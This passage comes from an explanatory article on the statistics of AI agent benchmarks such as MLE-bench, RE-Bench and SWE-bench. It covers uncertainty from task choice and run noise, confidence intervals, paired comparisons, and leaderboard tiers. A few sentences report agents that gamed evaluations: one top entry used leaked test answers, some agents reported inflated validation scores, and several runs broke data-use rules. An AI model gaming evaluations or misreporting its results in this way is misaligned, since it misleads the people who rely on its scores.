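A developer checking whether an update broke anything can use the fixed suite of tasks. But a claim that an agent is good at machine-learning engineering concerns the wider class of such tasks, as does any safety policy that treats a benchmark score as a measure of an ability.

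### The variance of an average over tasks

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and an agent runs K times on each. The agent's true average score on a task is the average it would get over an unlimited number of runs. The variance of these true averages across tasks (their mean squared distance from the overall mean) is the between-task variance, τ². The variance of single-run scores around their task's true average, averaged over tasks, is the run-to-run variance, σ².

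The uncertainty of the overall average follows in three steps.

1. Averaging K independent runs at one task divides the run-to-run variance by K, leaving σ²/K.
2. The measured score on a randomly drawn task varies because tasks differ and because runs differ. The variances add, giving τ² + σ²/K.
3. Averaging n independently drawn tasks divides this by n.

variance of the average = (τ² + σ²/K) / n

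The standard error is the square root of the variance. For the fixed suite, the tasks don't vary, so τ² drops out and the variance is σ²/(nK), which more runs can make arbitrarily small. For the wider class of tasks, more runs shrink only the second term, so the variance can't fall below τ²/n.

Miller works through a case in which the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance between questions, τ², is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of the same question, σ², is 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. For a benchmark with seven tasks, the standard error would be 18.9 percentage points with one run per task and 10.9 points with unlimited runs.

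The 2023 GPT-4 agent's results on MLAgentBench, from runs without the research log, show the same thing with real data. With eight runs per task, its 11 success rates have a variance of 0.081. Run-to-run noise accounts for about 0.015 of this, so τ² is roughly 0.066 and σ² is 0.117. Putting those values into the formula gives the standard error for other numbers of runs.

| Runs per task | Standard error for these 11 tasks | Standard error for the wider class |
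|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 points | 12.9 points |
| 3 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| 8 (actual) | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.8 |

A common mistake is to pool all the runs and treat each one as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Pooling the 400 runs gave the same average score, 48.25%, but a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3. More runs of the same 20 tasks would have shrunk the pooled standard error further.

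How much extra runs help depends on the kind of problem, even when the average score is the same. NIST compared two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each. On the table questions, the models' results varied less from run to run but more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore improve the precision of the table score less than that of the logic score.

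### What the ± on the MLE-bench leaderboard leaves out

Disarray, the top entry on the MLE-bench leaderboard, scores 77.78 ± 0.44. The 0.44 is the standard error over three repeats of the whole benchmark, and the two numbers imply that the repeats won 58, 58 and 59 medals. This error applies only to the score on this fixed set of tasks. Even for that score, it suggests too much precision, because three repeats are too few to estimate the spread well. A 95% interval that allows for this is about ±1.9 points.

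For the wider class, the calculation starts from a convenient fact about results that are either a success or a failure. Their between-task and run-to-run variances always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. With one run per task, the standard error is therefore

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With more runs per task, this is an upper limit on the uncertainty. The uncertainty reaches that limit when an agent solves each task either every time or never, because all the variance then lies between tasks, and extra runs don't reduce it.

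For Disarray, the upper limit on the standard error is √(0.778 × 0.222 / 75) = 0.048, or 4.8 points, about eleven times the printed ±0.44. The true standard error should be close to this limit, because the agent's three totals are so close together that it probably won nearly the same medals each time. Removing the run-to-run noise entirely would lower the 4.8 points by about 0.02. A 95% interval runs from about 68% to 87%, before any allowance for the leaked test answers that the agent used.

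The ± figure most clearly understates the uncertainty on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, where Disarray's entry is 90.91 ± 0.00. Disarray won medals in 20 of the 22 competitions in all three repeats, so its score did not vary. But a Wilson interval, which suits small samples of successes and failures, runs from about 72% to 97%. Four agents have an entry of 40.00 ± 0.00 on the 15 high-complexity competitions, and the Wilson interval for six medals in 15 attempts runs from 20% to 64%.

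### From 5 tasks to 200

The best MLAgentBench result that Huang and colleagues reported was 37.5%, by Claude 3 Opus over 13 tasks. Its standard error is at most √(0.375 × 0.625 / 13), or 13.4 points. Because 13 values give only a rough estimate of the spread, a 95% interval should be based on Student's t distribution and extend about 2.18 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96. The interval therefore extends at most 29 points to each side, from 8% to 67%.

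The standard error can be below its upper limit, because scores vary less between tasks when an agent solves many of them some of the time than when it always succeeds or always fails on each one. For the GPT-4 agent with 11 tasks, the upper limit is 12.6 points and the estimate from its actual results is 8.6, which still gives a 95% interval of about ±19 points around an average of 22.7%.

The table shows how precise a score can be with different numbers of tasks, assuming that the tasks are independent random draws and that each is either solved or not. The uncertainty is greatest when the average score is 50%.

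| Tasks | A suite of this size | Largest standard error | 95% Wilson interval for a score of 50% | 95% Wilson interval for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ResearchGym | 22.4 points | 17–83% | 57–100% |
| 7 | RE-Bench, MLRC-Bench | 18.9 | 20–80% | 65–100% |
| 13 | MLAgentBench | 13.9 | 26–74% | 77–100% |
| 22 | MLE-bench Lite | 10.7 | 31–69% | 85–100% |
| 75 | MLE-bench | 5.8 | 39–61% | 95–100% |
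| 200 | (none of the suites above) | 3.5 | 43–57% | 98–100% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. An agent that solves all seven tasks of a small suite could still have a true success rate of two thirds. With 75 tasks, a perfect score would rule out a true success rate much below 95%.

### Why the usual interval fails with few tasks

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Miller recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions. He considers the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

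Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept the usual 95% interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue against it for those with fewer than a few hundred, which they say include MLE-bench. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, generated 200 sets of results from each, and counted how often an interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions.

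For example, an agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of solving all seven tasks in a seven-task benchmark. If it does, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 7) = 0 and an interval of 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. Across all possible outcomes, the formula's 95% interval contains the true rate only 52% of the time, compared with 97% for a Wilson interval.

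The formula estimates the spread from the same few results as the average, so a lucky run of successes both raises the average and shrinks the error bar. This is less of a problem when the true rate is 50%, where the usual interval for seven tasks contains the true rate 87.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so their averaged results include many rates near 0% or 100%, where the method is least reliable.

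An interval can also include impossible scores. For 20 medals in 22 competitions, the usual method gives 79% to 103%. For Disarray's score on all 75 competitions, the usual method gives 68% to 87% and Wilson's method gives 67% to 86%. So for scores in this range, the choice of method matters a lot with 22 tasks but very little with 75.

### Better intervals and their limits at seven tasks

Wilson's method, from 1927, avoids estimating the spread from the observed rate. It considers every possible true rate, works out the spread that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. For an observed rate p over n tasks, with z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

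(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what someone believes about the true success rate before seeing any results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

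The bootstrap draws n results from the observed ones, with replacement, and computes their average. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages.

| Method | 4 of 7 tasks solved | 6 of 7 solved | 7 of 7 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual normal interval | 20–94% | 60–112% | 100–100% |
| Bootstrap | 14–86% | 57–100% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 25–84% | 49–97% | 65–100% |
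| Bayesian, uniform prior | 24–84% | 47–97% | 63–99.7% |

Like the normal interval, the bootstrap fails on a perfect score because the data contain no failures, so no resample does either. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely in small samples, even with 10,000 resamples, since more resampling does not add data.

Wilson and Bayesian intervals work well for samples this small, but with only seven tasks they are still wide. If an agent solves four of seven, the interval for its true rate runs from about a quarter to five sixths. The Bayesian interval also depends noticeably on the prior. A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one solved and one failed task to the data, which is a large addition to seven real tasks. Someone with good reason to expect a high or low score could use a different prior and get a narrower interval, but others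 might dispute that choice.

Both methods, in this simple form, also require each task to be scored as a success or failure. RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench give continuous scores, which call for an interval based on the t distribution, the bootstrap, or a more elaborate statistical model.

The Gemini agent's scores on the seven tasks in *MLRC-Bench* have a mean of 9.3 and a standard error of 5.9. It scored 43.1 on rainfall prediction and no more than 12.9 on any other task. With seven tasks, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.45, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from −5 to 24 and includes 0, the score of the starting code. These tasks alone therefore don't establish that the agent would, on average, improve on the starting code across research competitions of this kind.

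Even that interval is doubtful, because the t method assumes that scores are roughly normal, and one score here is more than three times the next highest. The bootstrap doesn't make that assumption, but about a third of its resamples leave out rainfall prediction, and the scores in those resamples average only about 3.7. The main uncertainty is how often the wider class contains a task on which the agent does as well as it did on rainfall, and no method can estimate that reliably from one example in seven.

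NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, this often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging. The method gains precision by making more assumptions about the data. Results from many agents on seven tasks would reveal a great deal about those seven, but any estimate of how much difficulty varies across the wider class of tasks would still rest on seven examples.

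### Similar tasks count for less

The formulas so far treat tasks as independent. If two tasks are nearly the same, an agent that solves one will usually solve the other, and the second result adds little information. For instance, MLE-bench Lite includes English and Russian versions of the same competition on converting written text to its spoken form.

Statisticians measure the effect with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between groups of related tasks. If every group contains m tasks, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

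design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of tasks by this factor gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. That number falls from the full number of tasks when ρ is 0 to the number of groups when ρ is 1.

Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, with and without an adjustment for questions that share a passage. The standard error was 1.34 points with the adjustment and 0.44 without it. By that measure, DROP is about as informative as a test with 1,000 independent questions.

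Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small tests from larger collections. In one collection, each template yields many school mathematics problems with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of a small language model's score was 2.7 points when the 100 problems in a test came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The estimated ρ was 0.74, so by the formula 100 problems from 10 templates are equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

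The effect was much weaker for bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where ρ was about 0.04 when tasks were grouped by software project. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random from the whole collection raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0, so the 40 tasks were as informative as about 26 chosen at random.

ResearchGym has 39 sub-tasks, about eight per paper. They would count as between six and seven independent tasks if they were as closely related as variants of a mathematics template, or about 31 if they were only as related as bugs in the same software project. The lower figure seems more plausible, since a paper's sub-tasks mostly depend on the same method. PostTrainBench's 28 combinations of test and base model are also related, because a technique that works for function calling on one base model will often work on the others.

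Adjusting for groups after the fact is hard when there are few of them. In Qiu's experiments with 10 templates, a 95% interval that ignored the grouping contained the target score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised this to 85%. With tasks from two software projects, resampling whole projects gave only 53%, and with one project it never worked, because there were no others to draw from. Qiu also estimated ρ from other data and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, and it then contained the target at least 93% of the time. For SWE-bench, earlier results from three to ten other agents were enough to predict the effect of grouping for a typical new agent. The same method could work for any benchmark with a public record of results by task.

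Tasks can have a high ρ without sharing a source. In a third collection, Qiu grouped mathematics problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. But when every test contained the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the extra uncertainty disappeared. The eight image-classification tasks in MLE-bench Lite may give similar results simply because they are all fairly easy. That would add uncertainty only if another suite of the same kind would have a different share of easy tasks.

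### Nobody drew these tasks at random

All these intervals for the wider class assume that the tasks are random draws from it. But Chan and colleagues picked their competitions deliberately, as did *MLRC-Bench*, and METR describes its RE-Bench tasks as hand-crafted. *AutoMLGen* (2025) says the manual screening behind MLE-bench guarantees that each task is authentic and relevant to current practice. The tasks may well be both, but that doesn't make them representative of the wider class.

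A critic can therefore object that no interval describes the wider class of problems. The 95% in a 95% interval has meaning only if the tasks were drawn at random, and there is no list of all machine-learning engineering problems to draw from. Milletarì and Kundu concede that independent draws are a modelling assumption, which the construction of a benchmark does not guarantee, and add that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

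A confidence interval based on a few tasks can be far from the score on a wider set if those tasks weren't chosen at random. MLE-bench Lite is an example, because its results can be compared with those on the full benchmark. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 scored 68.2% on Lite's 22 competitions, with a Wilson interval of 47% to 84%, but only 35.1% on all 75. A random choice of 22 competitions would almost never produce such a large miss. Lite contains only the low-complexity competitions, and how much that raised the score can't be calculated from the 22 results alone.

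These intervals are best defended as a measure of how sensitive the score is to the choice of tasks. They estimate roughly how much the average would have moved if the builders had picked other, similar competitions in the same way. On that reading, the interval applies only to tasks the builders might have picked that way, and it doesn't show how well an agent would do on real problems at hospitals or AI companies.

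In *FLYAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) test how well agents collect facts about fruit-fly genes from the scientific literature. They chose 100 genes through a series of filters, keeping those with the most usable annotations, so the set is not a random sample of the fly's roughly 17,000 protein-coding genes. They still bootstrap over the genes to compute intervals, but state that these show how sensitive the scores are to the set of genes, not the noise from running an agent again. They treat small gaps between agents' scores as patterns in the data rather than as evidence that one agent is better.

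This defence gives a good reason to keep the intervals. Without one, a reader sees 90.91 ± 0.00 and has no warning that replacing two competitions could have moved the score by nine points. The size of the wider class also matters less than one might expect. When n tasks are drawn at random from a finite collection of N, the between-task part of the variance is multiplied by 1 − n/N. If the 75 competitions had been a random draw from the 586 that Chan and colleagues screened, Disarray's standard error would be 4.5 points instead of 4.8. The factor is zero only when N equals n, as it does when the suite is treated as fixed.

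Choosing tasks deliberately can make a score more precise than choosing them at random. If a builder makes sure to include easy, medium and hard tasks, the mix of difficulty depends less on luck. In Qiu's experiments on SWE-bench, weighting the results so that each level of difficulty had its proper share lowered the standard deviation from 7.1 points to about 5.5. The gain is smaller on MLE-bench, where treating the shares of its three complexity groups as fixed lowers the standard error from 5.5 points to 4.9 for R&D-Agent with GPT-5, and only from 4.8 to 4.7 for Disarray, which does almost equally well on medium and hard tasks.

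## How many runs does it take to show that one agent is better?

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the difference between their scores can be much more precise than either score alone, because a hard task usually lowers both. One agent can still lead because of luck in the runs, and luck has a large effect when there are few tasks.

### Why identical runs end differently

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and usually picks each one partly at random from the likely continuations. An agent builds on what it has already written, so a small early difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces this in two runs of one agent that had to change Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. In the first run, the agent then planned to search for a particular class. It looked inside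 a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second run, it planned to check the source code, searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but the two Django runs, both run at that setting, still diverged. Rounding errors and the way servers process requests together can change the output. Setting one agent's temperature to zero moved the first difference in a typical pair of runs from token 5 to token 56, but the agent's scores varied as much as before, and its success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

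Training also adds randomness, as in the 2023 log where the same small network reached accuracies of 52.53% and 49.34%. How much this matters depends on the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each result by AUC, the chance that the trained model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The program used decision trees, which train far more repeatably than most neural networks, and retraining a finished program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent was typically 0.0107, more than 50 times as large, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents did.

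Many agents also split their data at random into training and validation sets, and *AIRA_2* notes that a lucky split can lead an agent to keep a weaker solution.

Time limits can turn a small delay into a complete failure. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of an agent five times each on four scientific tasks. On one task, predicting how RNA molecules fold, 72% of the configurations finished within the time limit in some runs but not others.

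### How large the noise is

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 resulting agents ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs. Most papers report a single pass through the benchmark, with one run per task. The best and worst of an agent's ten passes were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation across passes was typically 1.5 points. With that much variation, if one agent is truly two points better than another and each makes a single pass, the worse agent will score higher about one time in six.

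These figures come from 500 tasks, enough for most of the luck to average out. If the noise per task were the same, the standard deviation of a single pass would be about 7 points on 22 tasks and about 13 points on seven.

Toledo provides data to check this on MLE-bench Lite, with an agent based on OpenAI's o3 that attempted each of the 22 competitions 20 times. It won a medal every time in two competitions, never in five, and some of the time in the other 15. Its medal rates by competition imply that its overall score on a single pass has a standard deviation of 7.4 points, very close to the figure scaled from the bug-fixing tasks. Averaging three runs per task, the minimum that MLE-bench recommends, reduces this to 4.3 points. With three runs each, an agent that was truly five points better on these competitions would still score lower than its rival about one time in five. Toledo warns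 that three runs may be too few to rank agents reliably.

Toledo's main result was a rise in medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%. If both agents had this much noise, that gain would be 1.3 standard errors with three runs per task, which could easily be chance. With 20 runs per task, it would be 3.5 standard errors.

Wiedmann and colleagues compared the noise between repeated runs with the effect of changing the agent. Their configurations differed in model size, time limit, the information in the instructions, how the agent reasoned and how firmly the prompt told it to check its work. On the three tasks with a comparable score, about 54% of the variance came from repeating the same configuration, and the five choices together accounted for the remaining 46%. These figures exclude runs that did hardly better than a trivial answer, and including them raises the share from repetition to about 61%.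 The percentages depend on how different the configurations are, so repetition would account for a larger share in a study that compared only similar agents.

In the flight-delay study, which used a single task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The average AUCs of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

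### Comparing agents task by task

A paired comparison of two agents subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task, then averages the differences. This removes most of the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others, which affects both agents alike. The common method of checking whether the confidence intervals around the two agents' averages overlap wastes information, because that variation widens both intervals.

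In this invented example, two agents attempt the same seven tasks.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 86 | 6 |
| 2 | 75 | 64 | 11 |
| 3 | 61 | 50 | 11 |
| 4 | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| 5 | 35 | 26 | 9 |
| 6 | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 49 | 43 | 6 |
| Standard error | 11.0 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Taken separately, A's 95% interval runs from 22 to 76 and B's from 17 to 69, so they overlap almost completely. If the scores came from two unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the six-point lead would be √(11.0² + 10.5²), or 15.2 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

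The differences vary much less than the scores, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Dividing by √7 gives a standard error of 1.8 points. With seven tasks, the 95% interval for the mean difference extends 2.45 standard errors to each side, from 1.6 to 10.4 points, which excludes zero. The paired comparison shows that A is better, although neither agent's own score is known to within 25 points.

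Pairing helps only as far as the agents find the same tasks hard. In general,

variance of the difference = variance of A's average + variance of B's average − 2 × their covariance

where the covariance is large and positive if the two agents' scores rise and fall together across tasks. In the 2023 experiments on MLAgentBench, GPT-4 averaged 22.7% without the research log and 18.2% with it over 11 tasks. The standard error of this 4.5-point gap is 9.9 points unpaired and 6.4 points paired. Pairing removes about a third of the uncertainty, but the gap is still smaller than its standard error.

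When tasks are scored as success or failure and each agent gets one run per task, only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails help show which is better. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one. Five would all favour the same agent 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold, an agent therefore has to solve at least six tasks that its rival fails, or eight if the rival solves one that it fails. A five-task suite scored this way cannot show that one agent is better at that threshold, even if one solves every task and the other solves none. EurekAgent's lead of one competition in seven is also far too small to pass it.

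### How many runs, and how many tasks

Suppose s is the standard deviation of an agent's score from one pass to the next, and two agents each make n passes. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of s√(2/n). A test that raises a false alarm in 5% of cases requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

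n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if the standard deviation between runs (s) is 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs per task to detect a 2-point gain on the 500 bug-fixing tasks, and 36 to detect a 1-point gain, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

The same formula gives much larger numbers for machine-learning engineering. The table uses Toledo's results for the noise on MLE-bench and assumes that a seven-task suite would have the same noise per task as Lite.

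| Benchmark | Standard deviation of one pass | Runs per task to detect 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 1.5 points | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| MLE-bench, 75 tasks | 3.6 | 51 | 9 | 3 |
| MLE-bench Lite, 22 tasks | 7.4 | 214 | 35 | 9 |
| A seven-task suite | 13.1 | 671 | 108 | 27 |

The smallest entries are too low, because the formula assumes s is known, and one or two passes are too few to estimate it. For the single flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that detecting the differences they observed would take 39 to 113 runs per agent.

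These numbers apply only to this particular set of tasks. A claim that one agent is better on similar tasks in general must also allow for its lead varying from task to task. If D is the standard deviation of the differences between the agents' scores on each task, detecting an average lead of Δ takes about 7.85 × (D/Δ)² tasks. In the comparison of the two GPT-4 agents, D was 21 points, part of which was run-to-run noise. At that value, it would take about 35 tasks to detect an average lead of 10 points and about 140 to detect a lead of 5 points. The difference between two versions of the same agent may vary less across tasks, as in the invented example, and comparing them would then take far fewer tasks.

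### Sorting a leaderboard into tiers

A leaderboard of ten agents has 45 pairs to compare. If all ten agents were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false differences on average. Testing only the pairs with the largest gaps doesn't solve this, because picking them already involves comparing all 45.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, sort agents into tiers that a benchmark cannot separate statistically. They go down the ranking and start a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. To test for significance, they divide each pair's average difference by its standard error. They then shuffle the agents' names at random within each task many times, so that no agent is really better, and record the largest ratio that any pair reaches by chance in each shuffle.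 A pair's real difference is significant if its ratio exceeds the largest ratio in 95% of the shuffles. Once the pairs with the largest ratios pass, they repeat the test on the remaining pairs with a slightly lower threshold.

In simulations with ten equally good agents, this procedure wrongly split them 3% to 6% of the time. A simpler correction, applied only to the comparisons made on the way down the ranking, wrongly split them 11% to 24% of the time.

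When agents are scored by medals, this method splits the top ten on MLE-bench into four tiers. It puts the current top ten on SWE-bench Verified in a single tier, even though that benchmark has 500 tasks, probably because the leading MLE-bench agents are much further apart. MLE-bench's public leaderboard has entries at 77.8%, 61.3% and 50.7%, while the top ten on SWE-bench Verified are within 3.6 points of each other. Two agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equal, since a larger benchmark might separate them.

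### When partial credit helps

A medal is a yes-or-no result, so it discards most of the information in an agent's score. Dong and colleagues tested whether keeping more of that information would distinguish agents better. They rescored published runs on several benchmarks in three ways. The first gives a pass or fail against a reference result, such as a gold medal or the median human score. The second gives partial credit up to the reference. The third also rewards results beyond the reference, scoring a weak baseline as 0 and the reference as 1, with a maximum of 3.

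| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass or fail | Tiers with credit up to the reference | Tiers with credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| METR's task suite | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |
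| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

(The tiers are for the top ten agents, except on SWE-fficiency, which has results for seven.)

A pass mark separates only agents whose ability is close to it. ALE-Bench, for example, consists of 40 programming contests in which solutions can nearly always be improved. If the pass mark is the median human contestant's score, five models pass 39 of the 40 contests and the leaders can't be told apart. Giving credit for beating that contestant by a wide margin splits the leaders into three tiers. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score splits the newest top ten into two tiers, but 89% of the models released up to the end of 2025 then score zero on every contest.

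On MLE-bench, medals still separated the leading agents, so a continuous score had less information to add. It also added noise, because Kaggle metrics have no common unit and an agent's rescaled result is extremely high or low in a few competitions. Those competitions increase the spread of the task-by-task differences, which makes the same average lead less significant. A continuous score therefore doesn't necessarily give a finer ranking, at least on tasks as varied as these.

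### Can a self-improving agent beat its human-built rival?

In September 2026, the company Weco AI published *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which bases a large claim on small leads. The paper describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of a research agent, starting from a simplified version of AIDE, the scaffold used in MLE-bench. Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The paper reports that, on four benchmarks not used to select rewrites, the final agent matched or exceeded one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

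| Benchmark | Tasks | Repeats | Self-improved agent | Human-built agent | Lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 10 | 10 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 | 7.7 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 2.0 |
| MLE-bench Lite (average percentile) | 22 | 3 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 1.1 |
| FML-bench | 18 | 3 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.2 |

The ± figures are standard errors. With only three repeats, these are rough estimates, so a lead must be at least 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Only the ALE-Bench lead is clear. On the weather task, the human-built agent found a comparable solution in at most one of its three runs, which is suggestive but too little evidence for a firm ranking.

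The FML-bench result is a tie. The lead is 0.3 points on this benchmark, which has grown from eight tasks in 2025 to 18. By the sample-size formula, confirming a true lead that small would take almost 600 repeats per agent. An intermediate version of the self-improved agent scored 19.7, so all three scores are within 0.3 points of each other. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the margins between the leading agents on FML-bench are small compared with the standard error over repeats. Close results at the top are not unusual on this benchmark. *FML-bench* found that an agent that keeps improving its best solution nearly matched the best agent that searches a tree of alternatives.

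There is much stronger evidence that the rewrites improved the original agent. The original agent scored 15.0 ± 0.9 on FML-bench, 3.4 standard errors below the final version, and was also clearly worse on ALE-Bench and MLE-bench Lite.

Srikanth and colleagues then asked whether an improved agent was also better at producing further improvements. They put an intermediate version in charge of the rewriting, ran it three times, and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. They call the result inconclusive and say that running enough repeats to settle the question would be too expensive.

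### The luck of the best run

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the true value, the best of ten averages 1.54, and the best of 100 averages 2.5. On MLE-bench Lite, a developer who made three passes and published only the best would gain about 6 points without changing the agent.

The same thing happens when many different agents compete. Suppose ten agents are equally good on Lite and each reports an honest average over three runs per task. The leader's score would still be about 6.6 points too high on average, and would tend to fall if the agent ran again. The gap between first and last place would average about 13 points. A new agent that beats nine others by a few points may therefore have benefited from luck, even if its developers did nothing wrong.

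Publishing the best run also favours agents whose scores vary more from run to run. Suppose two agents have the same average score, but one has a standard deviation of 2 points and the other 8. The best of eight runs will be about 3 points above that average for the first agent and about 11 points above it for the second. MLRC-Bench has this bias because it publishes the best of eight runs.

Selection also happens within a single run, when an agent produces many candidate solutions and submits the one with the best validation score. Toledo followed AIDE over 24 hours and found that its medal rate as judged by validation scores kept rising, while its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Choosing each run's final solution by its test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. *AIRA_2* attributes this gap to agents using the same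 validation data to guide the search and to pick the final solution, and sometimes reporting inflated validation scores.

A better way of choosing candidates would probably gain less than the 9 to 13 points, which are useful as an upper limit. Picking the highest test score among many candidates favors those that were lucky on the test set. Toledo found that submitting the three candidates with the best validation scores, and counting the best result, recovered about 10 points, but this also uses the test answers to pick the winner.

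AIDE² keeps the best of up to 100 versions of an agent. The grade of its best version rose from 0.703 to 0.778, but some of that rise may be luck. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky result can misdirect the rest of the search, because each accepted version becomes the starting point for later rewrites. To reduce this risk, they graded each version on data that the agent being rewritten never saw. About a quarter of the rewrites they rejected had beaten the current best version on the visible scores. Testing the winners on four other benchmarks was the more important safeguard, since luck on the selection tasks does not carry over to new ones.

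Keeping the best run makes sense for someone who wants a good model and doesn't need to know which agent is better. In the flight-delay study, choosing the best of three runs on separate evaluation data typically raised the final AUC by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings. But Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first had to discard ten of the 312 runs for breaking the rules on using data. Those ten included the seven highest scores, and removing them lowered the top AUC from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

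To rank agents fairly, a developer can use any number of runs to pick the best version of its own agent, as long as the published comparison uses new runs of both that version and its rival, and includes every new run.

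## Which errors would remain however many tasks there were?

Luck in the choice of tasks or in a single run raises a score about as often as it lowers it, so its effect shrinks as a benchmark grows. A systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks give away their answers, and an agent solves those tasks only for that reason. Its score is 5 points too high whether the benchmark has 20 tasks or 20,000. With 100 tasks, the standard error for an agent that scores about 50% is also 5 points. In a larger benchmark, the leaks would usually distort the score more than chance does, and the narrower confidence interval would make the wrong score look more certain.

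### Faulty tasks in MLE-bench

OpenAI's published list of known faults in MLE-bench covers 11 of the 75 competitions, including five of the 22 in MLE-bench Lite.

| Competition | Known fault | In Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Random Acts of Pizza | A data field gives away the outcome | Yes |
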